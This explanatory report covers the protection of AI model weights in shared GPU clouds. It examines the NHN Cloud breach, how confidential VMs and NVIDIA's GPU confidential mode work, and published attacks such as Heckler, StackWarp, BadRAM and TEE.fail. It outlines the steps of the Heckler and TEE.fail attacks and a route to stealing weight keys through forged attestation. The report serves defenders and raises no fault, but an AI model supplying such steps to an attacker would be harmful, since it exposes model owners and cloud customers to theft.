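NHN Cloud has not named the driver flaws or the affected driver version. According to 东方财富网, its notice also omits the number of affected customers and the attackers' identity. Antipov (2026) reports in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* that the company was still trying to determine exactly when the attackers had succeeded.

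ThreatRoundup lists five high-severity driver flaws from NVIDIA's September bulletin as possible causes, but found no evidence that the attackers used any of them. Fixes for those five had been available for 60 days before the first recorded attempt, but prompt patching would not have helped if the attackers used a flaw that NVIDIA did not know about. NVIDIA published another driver flaw, CVE-2026-65152, the day after NHN Cloud's notice, but nothing public connects it to the breach. Until NHN Cloud or NVIDIA identifies the flaws the attackers used, other providers can't check whether they have fixed them.

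It is also unclear how a driver flaw let anyone into a container. An attacker normally has to run code on a machine before they can send requests to its GPU driver, so a driver flaw is much more useful for escaping a container than for entering one. The attackers may have started in one container, as a customer or with a stolen account, and used the flaw to reach others. In its description, NHN Cloud does not rule this out, but it does not explain how they first ran code there.

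How the attackers got from the containers to the hypervisors is just as uncertain. If the containers ran directly on a host, a driver flaw could have given the attackers root there. If the containers ran inside guests, the attackers could have used a second flaw, perhaps in a vGPU manager, or logged in to the hypervisors with an administrator's stolen credentials.

Some evidence suggests that the attackers used stolen credentials. 이 reports that the attacker took over administrator permissions for computing infrastructure and then installed malware. NHN Cloud revoked credentials and shut down part of a management tool, which also fits this explanation. So does the spread to Pangyo, because a driver flaw on one machine does not by itself give access to another data centre. The attackers most likely combined a driver flaw with overly broad permissions, although NHN Cloud has not confirmed this.

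차 mentions an unconfirmed suggestion that the attackers used ARTEX, an AI-based penetration testing tool. Even if they did, NHN Cloud would need to fix the same flaws.

According to the same report, NHN Cloud's security staff fell from 38.8 people in 2023 to 37.8 last year, and its security spending fell from 4.5 to 3.01 percent of revenue. These declines are weak evidence that underinvestment caused the breach. Revenue grew by more than half over the same period, so the percentages imply that spending rose slightly, from about 6.4 billion to 6.5 billion won. NHN Cloud also spent a larger share of its revenue on security than its rivals Naver Cloud and KT Cloud.

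### A guest has no protection from its host

ThreatRoundup advises customers who rent shared GPUs to ask their provider about driver updates on the host. This advice is sensible for vGPUs and for containers on a shared machine. With passthrough, the driver is in the customer's guest, so the customer usually has to update it. In all of these arrangements, the customer's data also depends on the hypervisor's security.

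Ordinary guest isolation protects the host and other guests from a malicious guest, but it doesn't protect a guest from an attacker who controls the host. The hypervisor manages the page tables that confine each guest, so an attacker who controls it can read or change any guest's memory. They can copy a model's weights as the weights pass through that memory to the GPU, or alter the guest's kernel to give themselves access. On a host with vGPUs, they can also use the host's driver to reach the card's memory.

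A customer's own precautions do little against this attacker. Encrypting disks and network connections doesn't protect the data, because the guest has to decrypt it before using it. Fully patching the guest doesn't make it harder to read either. 차 describes the same concern in the South Korean industry, that a company can strengthen its own security and still lose data when attackers break into a cloud it shares with others.

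The customer may also be unable to tell that it happened. The log search that NHN Cloud recommended can reveal a guest that contacted the attackers' addresses, and a match is good reason to replace every credential on that guest. The absence of a match is much less informative, because an attacker on the hypervisor can copy a guest's memory and send it out through the host's network connection, leaving nothing in the guest's logs.

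## How confidential virtual machines keep the host out

An attacker with root on an ordinary host can read a guest's memory and copy its virtual disk. They can also pause the guest, save a snapshot of its memory and disk, and run that snapshot elsewhere as often as they like. If they replace the kernel on the guest's disk with one that contains a back door, the guest will load it the next time it boots.

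With a confidential VM, the customer relies on the processor's maker, not the host's owner, to protect the guest from the host. The hypervisor still starts the guest and gives it memory and processor time, but the processor prevents the hypervisor from reading or altering the guest's private memory. The two main designs for servers are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

### Encrypting and fixing memory in place

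*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential VM has its own temporary encryption key. The processor's memory controller uses the key to encrypt data written to the memory chips and decrypt it when it is read back. No software on the host holds the key, so an attacker who copies the guest's memory gets only ciphertext.

AMD developed its protection in stages. Its *SEV-SNP Overview* lists SEV, which encrypts memory, and SEV-ES, which also protects registers. Registers are small stores inside the processor that hold the values a program is working on, and without SEV-ES, a hypervisor could read them whenever it interrupted the guest.

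Neither stage stopped the host from moving encrypted data around. The hypervisor still controlled the page tables that confine the guest, so it could swap two pages (remapping) or put back an old copy of one (replay). For example, if an administrator removed a stolen account from a page listing who may log in to the guest, a hostile host could restore the earlier encrypted page and make the account work again without decrypting anything.

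SEV-SNP, which AMD introduced with its 2021 server processors, prevents this with a reverse-map table. According to AMD (2022), the table links each page of the machine's physical memory to an address in a guest. The processor checks the table when software uses a page, and blocks the access if the guest's page tables don't match it or if the host tries to write to a guest's private page. The guest also has to accept each page before using it, so the host can't substitute another one without the guest noticing. As the security company enclaive summarizes it, a guest that reads its private memory gets either the last value it wrote there or an error.

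TDX achieves much the same by taking control of the private page tables away from the hypervisor. The TDX module, a small program signed by Intel, manages them instead. According to Intel, the module runs in a special processor mode and in a reserved area of memory. The hypervisor must request each change from the module, which records which pages it has allocated.

Intel's *TDX Module* also lists a 28-bit integrity code for private memory. If someone alters the encrypted data, the code should no longer match. A random alteration has about one chance in 268 million of going unnoticed.

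These descriptions explain how the designs are meant to work. AMD (2020) warns readers to treat its account of SEV-SNP as a set of goals, and researchers have since found flaws in both companies' products.

### Measuring what the host starts

Encrypted memory doesn't help if the guest is malicious. The host supplies the first software a guest runs, so it could supply a version that sends the customer's secrets to the attacker.

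Trusted firmware on the processor, or the TDX module, calculates a hash of the guest's initial contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. The host can still start modified software, but it can't give that software the original's fingerprint.

The fingerprint usually covers only what is in memory when the guest starts, such as its boot firmware. That firmware then has to check the kernel, and the kernel has to check the programs on the disk. If the customer leaves out one of these checks, the host can replace whatever comes after it without changing the fingerprint.

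The guest can then request an attestation report. According to Automata's *AMD SEV-SNP*, the report contains the fingerprint, the guest's security policy, the platform version, and any data the guest adds. The processor signs the report, and a chain of certificates links the signature to AMD. These details matter to the customer. For example, an old platform version may have a known flaw, and a policy that allows debugging may let the host read the guest's memory.

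Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. A guest running a version of LMCache with the pickle flaw would pass attestation if its owner had approved that version, and an attacker could then exploit the flaw inside the confidential VM.

### How a model's key reaches the guest

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented machine without revealing the weights to the cloud provider. It encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key in a key service it controls.

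1. The host starts the company's guest, and the processor records the guest's fingerprint. The host can copy the encrypted weights from the virtual disk but can't read them.
2. The guest creates a pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in the guest's protected memory.
3. The company's key service sends the guest a random number. The guest asks the processor for an attestation report that includes this number and a hash of the public key.
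4. A verifier checks the report's signature and certificates, the platform version and the security policy. It also compares the guest's fingerprint with the one the company has approved.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the guest's public key and sends it. The guest decrypts this key in protected memory and uses it to unlock the weights.

The random number prevents the host from presenting an old report. Including the public key prevents the host from forwarding a genuine guest's report but asking the company to encrypt its reply with a key the host controls. The host can still refuse to deliver any of these messages, which stops the model from running but doesn't reveal the company's key.

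The company has much less control after the last step. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically happening once, at start-up. If the company later discovers a flaw in the approved software, it can refuse to release the key to new guests, but it can't take the key back from a running guest that already has it.

A cloud provider that runs the verifier for its own machines could approve a guest that should have failed. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that customers of Google Cloud's Confidential Space, a service for computing on shared sensitive data, can have Intel check the evidence instead. On a machine with TDX, this adds no new company to trust, because the customer already depends on Intel's processor.

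### Extending the protection to the GPU

The guest now has the weights, but it must send them to a GPU. With ordinary passthrough, they cross the connection between the processor and the card unencrypted, and an attacker with root on the host can access the card's memory. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This mode works only with a confidential VM on the processor.

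NVIDIA has published few details of this mode. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of it by studying patents and the open parts of the driver, and by recording the driver's communication with an H100.

When the guest starts, its kernel driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it, 32 of them for the engines that copy data. Each direction of communication has a separate key, so an attacker can't send the guest's own message back to it as if it came from the GPU.

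The processor normally keeps every device, including the GPU, out of a confidential VM's private memory. The guest therefore encrypts its data and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host, the guest and the GPU can access. The GPU reads the data and decrypts it on the card. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each message has an authentication tag and depends on a counter that both ends keep. If the host alters a message, the tag no longer matches, and if the host resends an old one, decryption fails because the receiver's counter has moved on.

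Once on the card, the weights go into a protected region of the GPU's memory. A hardware firewall keeps the host out of this region, but the weights are unencrypted there because the GPU has to calculate with them. NVIDIA doesn't promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read all the H100's control registers from outside. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, the share fell to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 fields. Some of these fields are presumably necessary for managing the card, and the test did not show that any of them leaks a customer's data. The researchers recommend that NVIDIA document what the fields do, because outsiders can't rule out a leak until it does.

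The GPU needs its own attestation, because a host could otherwise attach a compromised card to a genuine confidential VM. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create a signing key, and signs a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares these records with reference values from NVIDIA and checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.

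For the company in the example, the fourth step should therefore include evidence from both the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation service can check the two together before the company releases its key.

The kernel driver remains just as important in confidential mode. It runs in the guest and holds the keys for communicating with the card, so an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel also defeats the GPU's protection.

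### What changes with Blackwell and Rubin

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. On Hopper, a customer can assign all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential VM, but the traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts that traffic as well. In August 2025, the release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed only single-GPU confidential modes for Blackwell, but by June 2026 researchers were testing NVLink encryption on eight GPUs at once.

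Blackwell can also support direct access to a guest's private memory, which would make bounce buffers unnecessary. The guest would check the GPU's identity before accepting it as a trusted device, and the hardware would encrypt the connection between them. The processor has to support this too. Slides from Intel (2024) describe TDX Connect, Intel's version of this support, as a way to avoid the copying and encryption that earlier versions of TDX require.

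NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends the protected area to a whole rack. According to NVIDIA, one rack combines 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a single security domain. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) adds that the rack encrypts data on every connection. The processors are NVIDIA's own, so customers no longer have to trust AMD or Intel as well. However, a serious flaw or a stolen signing key at NVIDIA could affect both the processors and the GPUs.

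### The cost in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on one server with confidential computing on and off. The server had eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX. The table combines these results with NVIDIA's tests on B300 GPUs and the H100 results from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025). Inference figures give the loss of throughput, and training figures give the extra time. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

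| Workload | GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 8 B200s | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 8 B200s | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024-token answers | B300s | 1.0–7.5% |
| Language model inference | H100 | 4–8% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 13% |
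| Training the same model, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200s | 11% |

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The delays come mostly from communication, both with the processor and between GPUs.

Sending one piece of work to a B200 takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. The extra time can add up because a server may send many pieces of work for each token it generates. In one vLLM test, researchers counted about 185 per step. At roughly 12 extra microseconds each, these account for almost all of the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a long series of operations and submitting it as one piece of work.

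The loss of more than a third on standard SGLang had a related cause. The server normally copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A patched version of SGLang that moves the copying to a separate worker reduced the loss to under 1 percent in most tests. The researchers measured the two losses on different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. However, they also report that the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode, so most of the improvement is probably real.

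Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. It is heaviest while a model reads a prompt, so it slows short answers most, because the delay is spread over fewer tokens. It also slows training, since the GPUs constantly exchange results. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead as 10 to 13 percent, which leaves out their own 8-bit result of 24 percent.

Only two of NVIDIA's 14 test configurations reached the 98 percent of normal performance that the company advertises, and the typical loss was about 3.5 percent. Both NVIDIA and Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, sell confidential computing and benefit when the reported loss is small. Chrapek and colleagues, who include researchers at ETH Zurich, found a similar loss on the H100, which makes the companies' results for well-configured inference easier to believe.

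There is much less evidence for large training runs, which spread a model over many servers. Confidential mode on the B200 system blocks direct transfers between a network card and the GPU's memory, so data has to take a slower route through the processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this slowdown, which could be much larger than the slowdown within one server.

### Services that use confidential VMs

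Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the models on a person's phone or computer. It originally ran only on Apple chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of it would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs.

Apple decides which software the service may run, and its devices send data only to machines that can prove they are running it. Apple also promises to publish the software for outside researchers to inspect. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the hosts, and that Google's Titan chip checks how each machine starts.

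Users still have to trust Apple to approve only safe software, and Intel and NVIDIA to build secure chips. Google keeps physical control of the machines. To limit this dependence, Apple keeps a permanent record of the hardware in use and requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. It also checks the host's software instead of relying only on the confidential VM to keep a hostile host out. This design is more cautious than most customers could build themselves, though Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

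Google's Private AI Compute gives users fewer independent checks of this kind, because Google both provides the service and runs the infrastructure. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that works across a person's devices. Apple's service is designed not to keep data after it answers a request. Persistent data is probably harder to protect, since it must outlast the temporary key of any one confidential VM. Some system must store a longer-lasting key and control which future guests receive it.

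A company that rents a confidential GPU machine can choose its own software and hold its own keys. It has to trust the chipmakers and its own developers, but not the cloud provider's administrators. According to Google Cloud's release notes, a confidential machine with one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU became available in preview on 16 June 2026. Google calls the processor's protection AMD SEV, a name AMD also uses for the whole family. Customers should therefore check the attestation report to see whether they have SEV-SNP, because plain SEV doesn't prevent replay.

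Companies that buy access to somebody else's model also have to trust the vendor's software. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026 so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider could see customers' data. But Cohere writes the software that handles the prompts, and attestation wouldn't reveal whether approved software secretly kept a copy of them. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check for this.

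Confidential computing is also spreading to other AI chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes the TPU 8tx, announced by Google in November 2026, which combines Google's accelerators with AMD processors. Selected customers will be able to install it in their own data centres, where attestation would let a model's owner check a machine that somebody else operates. Google has not yet published important details of the TPU 8tx's security.

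### What the host can and cannot do

The host can still pause or stop a confidential VM at any time, because it controls the VM's processor time, network and power. A snapshot of a confidential VM is much less useful to an attacker than one of an ordinary VM, because the memory in it is encrypted. The encryption also complicates normal maintenance. Google needed special support to move running confidential VMs between hosts without exposing their memory, and Lugani and Narjala announced this support for one type of machine in June 2026.

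The table shows what SEV-SNP and TDX are designed to block. It assumes that the guest encrypts its disk and that the owner releases the key only after checking the attestation report.

| Host's action | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guest's memory | Possible | Blocked |
| Alter the guest's memory | Possible | Blocked |
| Replace the guest's software | Possible | Blocked from obtaining the owner's key, because the fingerprint no longer matches |
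| Copy the guest's disk | Possible, and the host can take the disk's key from memory | Possible, but the host can't decrypt the copy |
| Stop the guest | Possible | Possible |

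## What a hostile host can still do to a confidential guest

An intruder with root on the host can stop a confidential VM, watch how it behaves and feed it misleading inputs. Someone with physical access to the server's memory modules can do much more. Researchers have also found flaws that let the host do things the designs were supposed to prevent. Processor makers have fixed some of these flaws and declined to fix others.

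### Stopping and watching the guest

The host can disrupt the guest selectively instead of stopping it completely. For example, it could let a model server answer its users but block the server's security updates. Gu and colleagues point out that confidential computing does not guarantee availability on either the processor or the GPU.

The host can't read the guest's memory, but it can often tell which parts the guest is using. AMD's *TDXRay*, a bulletin about research on Intel's TDX, describes a tool that runs on the host and traces a guest's memory accesses by page and even by cache line, a block of typically 64 bytes. This reveals a secret whenever the secret determines which memory addresses a program accesses. For instance, if a program looks up each word of a prompt in a table, the locations it reads may reveal the words.

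The usual defence is constant-time code, which takes the same time and accesses the same memory locations whatever the secret is. AMD recommends it to developers and says that these attacks are outside the threat model of its SEV-SNP, the list of attacks that the design is meant to resist.

Developers of encryption software often write constant-time code, but developers of AI software probably rarely do. According to the survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a language model generates text through a predictable series of memory accesses that an attacker may be able to observe. Researchers have not yet systematically studied what these accesses reveal when the model runs inside a confidential VM. Prompts are probably at more risk than weights, because a model reads most of its weights in much the same order whatever their values are.

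### Heckler's false interrupts

A guest has to accept some input from the host, including interrupts, which are signals that make the processor pause a program and run a short kernel routine. The guest needs interrupts to keep time and to detect when network data arrives. *Heckler* (2024) showed that a host could use them to attack both SEV-SNP and TDX guests.

One of the interrupts exists so that old 32-bit programs can make system calls. The kernel reads the number of the requested call from a register and later puts the result in the same register. The host could use this to log in to the guest with a wrong password:

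1. The host watches which memory pages the guest uses, and so recognises when the login program has just checked the password.
2. The check has failed, so the register contains zero. The host injects the interrupt.
3. The guest's kernel treats the zero as the number of a system call. It runs that call and replaces the zero with an error code.
4. The login program resumes. It treats any value other than zero as a successful check, so it lets the attacker in.

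Encryption did not help, because the guest's own kernel made the change. Linux developers fixed the flaw by making the kernel reject this interrupt when it comes from outside the guest. Customers have to install the fix themselves because it is in the guest's kernel.

### StackWarp and its fix

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes a flaw in AMD's processors that an attacker can also exploit with software alone. A running program uses an area of memory called the stack to store temporary values and the addresses it must return to after each function. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. In AMD's processors, a component called the stack engine tracks changes to this pointer.

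A processor core can run two threads at once. A hypervisor on one thread could change an undocumented setting that affects the stack engine, shifting the stack pointer of a guest on the other thread. The guest would then read the wrong values from its stack and might, for example, skip a password check. CISPA, the German research centre where most of the team works, reports successful attacks on the remote login program OpenSSH, on sudo, which lets users run commands as root, and on RSA private keys.

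AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, server manufacturers received the microcode in July 2025, six months before AMD made the flaw public.

Only the host's operator can install microcode, so a customer has to check that the operator has installed a safe version. The attestation report includes the microcode version, and AMD lists the lowest safe version for most of the affected processors. A key service that does not enforce this minimum would still give a model's key to a guest on a vulnerable machine.

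AMD rated the flaw Low, with a score of 3.2. Its vector lists no effect on confidentiality and a low effect on integrity, which is hard to reconcile with the theft of private keys. If both ratings were high, the score would be 7.9. The vector also lowers the score because the attacker needs high privileges on the host. That is normally reasonable, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect guests from an attacker with those privileges.

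A later attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors (Milan) is more serious. AMD derives each chip's attestation keys from a secret seed inside the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the seed using only software. They exploited a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on the small security processor that signs attestation reports. Weak access controls then let them read the seed.

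Anyone with the seed can presumably forge reports for that chip, including reports that list its firmware as fully updated. An update can't replace the seed, because it is built into the chip. Customers who want protection from the host therefore have good reason to avoid Milan.

### Four attacks on memory modules

Encrypted data travels between the processor and separate memory modules on the motherboard. Someone with physical access to the modules can alter them or insert an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot.

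In BadRAM, published in December 2024, researchers altered the chip that reports a memory module's size to the processor. According to SecurityWeek, they doubled the apparent size, so two addresses led to the same location. The processor protected one address, but the host could use the other to overwrite encrypted data or restore an old copy. The researchers could then make a guest with altered software pass attestation without stealing a key.

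AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* describes a firmware fix that checks for such duplicate addresses at startup. The attestation report shows whether this check succeeded. AMD also warns that some memory modules do not lock the chip, so an attacker with root on the host could alter it without physical access to the machine.

Battering RAM got past the start-up check. Its researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say their interposer behaves normally during start-up and later "turns malicious", redirecting protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attack worked against SEV-SNP and against SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of one program instead of a whole guest.

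WireTap's interposer only records encrypted traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built it from second-hand electronics. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. They built their equipment for less than $1,000 with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

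| Attack | What the researchers altered or attached | Equipment cost | Affected processors | Attestation keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Size data on a memory module | Under $10 | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generations | Not needed to defeat attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 interposer that redirects addresses | About $50 | Intel third-generation Xeon with SGX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Within reach on Intel, according to Intel |
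| WireTap | DDR4 interposer that records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel third-generation Xeon with SGX | Obtained from Intel |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 interposer that records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Obtained from Intel, but not from AMD |

### Recovering a key from encrypted traffic

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the deterministic memory encryption in server processors. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted data is the same both times, so an attacker can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it.

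TEE.fail's main target was an Intel program that signs attestation keys. For each signature, it generates a new secret number and uses it in a long calculation.

1. The attacker attaches the interposer, which can observe only one of the server's memory channels. They also need root on the host, so that they can change its kernel to put the signing program's data on that channel.
2. The signing program fills a table with values it will need. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry.
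3. The program works through the secret number a few bits at a time, and those bits determine which entry it reads. If it uses four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries.
4. The attacker matches each encrypted read to an entry, which reveals the next few bits.
5. Once the attacker knows the whole number, they can calculate the private key from the finished signature.

The attack needed only one signature, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the whole attack took three minutes. On an AMD Zen 5 machine, the researchers used a similar method to extract a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential VM. OpenSSL's constant-time code did not prevent this because the attacker compared the values it read, not their locations.

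The method would be much less useful for reading a model's weights directly, because the attacker can recognise only values they have already matched to encrypted data. An attacker who wants the weights would do better to steal a key that decrypts them.

Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because they encrypted the same value differently each time. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has said that new microcode can't change the encryption on existing processors, so a full fix would need new hardware.

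### Why a stolen key also defeats GPU attestation

TEE.fail obtained an Intel-certified key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. All SGX and TDX attestation on that machine depends on this key. With it, the researchers could sign an attestation report for any software, even software running unprotected on any processor.

The researchers presented a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not need to steal a key from an NVIDIA GPU. A GPU's report shows that the card is genuine and in confidential mode, but the customer relies on the guest's software to confirm that the card is attached to that guest. An attacker who forges the processor's report can pass off their own software as the approved guest.

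In the earlier example of a company that rents a machine for its model, the company's key service would accept both reports and send the attacker the key to the weights. The attacker could then decrypt the weights on an ordinary machine. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the false GPU attestation with a notebook service and a language model's web interface, both built on a toolkit called dstack.

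An attacker can also use a stolen key far from the machine it came from. For example, they could buy a server, extract its key at home, then break into a cloud provider's host over the network and use the key to forge reports. This would work if the customer accepts any genuine Intel processor. Customers can prevent it by accepting only processors they know are in a secure building. Intel (2025) says machine owners can help by identifying their own processors' certificates. Apple's permanent record of the hardware in its Private Cloud Compute can serve the same purpose.

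### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD and Intel do not regard the interposer attacks as flaws they need to fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for Battering RAM because the attack is outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. AMD took the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks, and cites a paper it published in 2021. It does not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged. Scanners that look for CVEs will therefore not warn customers about these attacks.

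AMD and Intel have helped where doing so takes little effort. AMD issued a CVE and a fix for BadRAM, perhaps because firmware could detect the attack and some versions of it needed no physical access. On fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, Intel recommends an integrity mode that gives extra protection against Battering RAM's redirected addresses but would not stop an interposer that only records traffic.

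Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use confidential computing because they do not want to trust whoever operates the hardware. They describe blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation, so the person the design should protect against has physical access to the machine.

In an ordinary cloud, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building. According to a 2026 primer on AMD's SEV-SNP, the design trusts that company not to attack the hardware but does not trust it to run the hypervisor. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers behind the Battering RAM attack work, says the attack leaves no trace and names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as realistic threats.

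The manufacturers state this limit openly in their technical documents, and it is sensible for a large, well-guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that such sites resist physical attacks better. But the limit means that a confidential VM can't protect customers from their cloud provider in the way many of them expect. The researchers' argument is strongest for small GPU rental firms and networks of strangers' machines, where the customer has little idea who can open the server.

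### What the GPU link reveals

NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the contents of messages between the guest's driver and the GPU System Processor, but Gu and colleagues found that the host can still see each message's sequence number and how many pieces it contains. In tests on an H100, they identified 1,588 types of command, and this information was sometimes enough to infer a command's type with high accuracy.

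The host could also change the pointers that mark where the message queue begins and ends. Without the encryption key, it could not forge commands, but it might make the driver or GPU repeat, skip or reorder genuine ones. The researchers did not show that this exposed a customer's data.

Transfer times leaked a little more information. Over one guest's lifetime, the researchers timed 4,394 small transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor. Those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could tell them apart.

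Another weakness is in memory scrubbing, in which the GPU erases data that a program no longer needs. The GPU checks a signature on each command to erase memory, but the signal that it has finished is unprotected, so a hostile host might fake that signal while the data is still being erased.

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information and making response times less revealing. Their results are reassuring about the encryption of the driver's own data, but they could not fully examine the path that carries prompts and weights because the CUDA software that controls it is closed-source. They also tested only one GPU at a time.

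Nobody has published a test of Rowhammer against a GPU in confidential mode, or flipped bits in the HBM on NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs. The weights are unencrypted on the card, so encryption would not protect them from such an attack. But the attacker would first have to run code on the GPU, and the card's firewall makes that difficult from outside the guest, so a malicious user inside the guest is the more likely attacker.

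### Flaws inside the guest

No protection against the host can prevent an attack through the guest's own software, such as a pickle flaw in its model server. The processor decrypts memory for any program that the guest's kernel allows to read it, so the attacker's code can read the same weights and prompts as the server, and an attacker who gains root controls the whole guest.

A hostile host is especially well placed to exploit such flaws because it controls the guest's virtual network. Ray's job interface traditionally relied on a private network to keep outsiders away, but the host is already on that network. The host could submit a job, using a token copied from unencrypted traffic if necessary, and Ray would run it inside the protected guest. Every service in a confidential VM therefore needs its own authentication and encrypted connections, even if only the customer's other machines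 use it.

Someone with the right permissions can get the data without attacking the guest. If a company stores an unencrypted copy of its weights in the cloud provider's ordinary storage, anyone with access to that storage can take them. An employee who can change the list of approved fingerprints in the key service could approve a malicious guest, which would then pass attestation and receive the key.

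### How much damage isolation prevents

A confidential VM helps most against a remote intruder with root on the host. The malware on NHN Cloud's hypervisors, for example, would have read only encrypted memory from an up-to-date confidential VM. The intruder could still interrupt the service, study its traffic, or exploit an unpatched flaw such as StackWarp. To copy the weights, they would probably need a flaw in the guest or processor, or a stolen attestation key that the customer's key service accepts.

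A dishonest administrator who works only through software has much the same powers, but more time and better opportunities. They can delay microcode updates or move a customer to older hardware. Strict attestation rules can catch both, because the key service can refuse machines with old microcode or unfamiliar processors. Isolation therefore prevents most theft by this administrator, as long as the provider does not also give them unsupervised access to the server room.

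Isolation prevents much less against someone with physical access to the hardware. TEE.fail requires an interposer and control of the host's kernel, and the machine's owner can easily have both. The attack takes skill, but the equipment is cheap compared with the value of a leading model's weights. Memory inside the GPU's package is still much harder to probe than a separate memory module, but an attacker who can obtain the key to the weights doesn't need to probe it. A company that would not trust the machine's owner with its weights should not send them to that machine, even if it passes attestation.

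## Patching and least privilege in GPU clusters

Vendors have fixed most of the published flaws in frameworks, container tools and GPU drivers, but a fix protects a cluster only after an administrator installs it. On GPU machines, installing it usually means stopping running jobs. Until the fix is installed, the damage an attacker can do depends largely on which permissions the cluster's users and programs hold.

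### Why a driver update stops work

The kernel can't unload the old GPU driver while any program is using it. NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* describes how the GPU Operator updates each machine in a Kubernetes cluster:

1. It stops Kubernetes from placing new jobs on the machine.
2. If the administrator has asked it to, it waits for certain jobs to finish.
3. It removes the remaining containers that use a GPU.
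4. It unloads the old kernel driver, then installs and loads the new one.
5. It tests the new driver and lets the machine accept jobs again.

By default, the operator skips the wait in the second step and gives containers five minutes to stop before it deletes them by force. A training job could lose any progress made since its last checkpoint.

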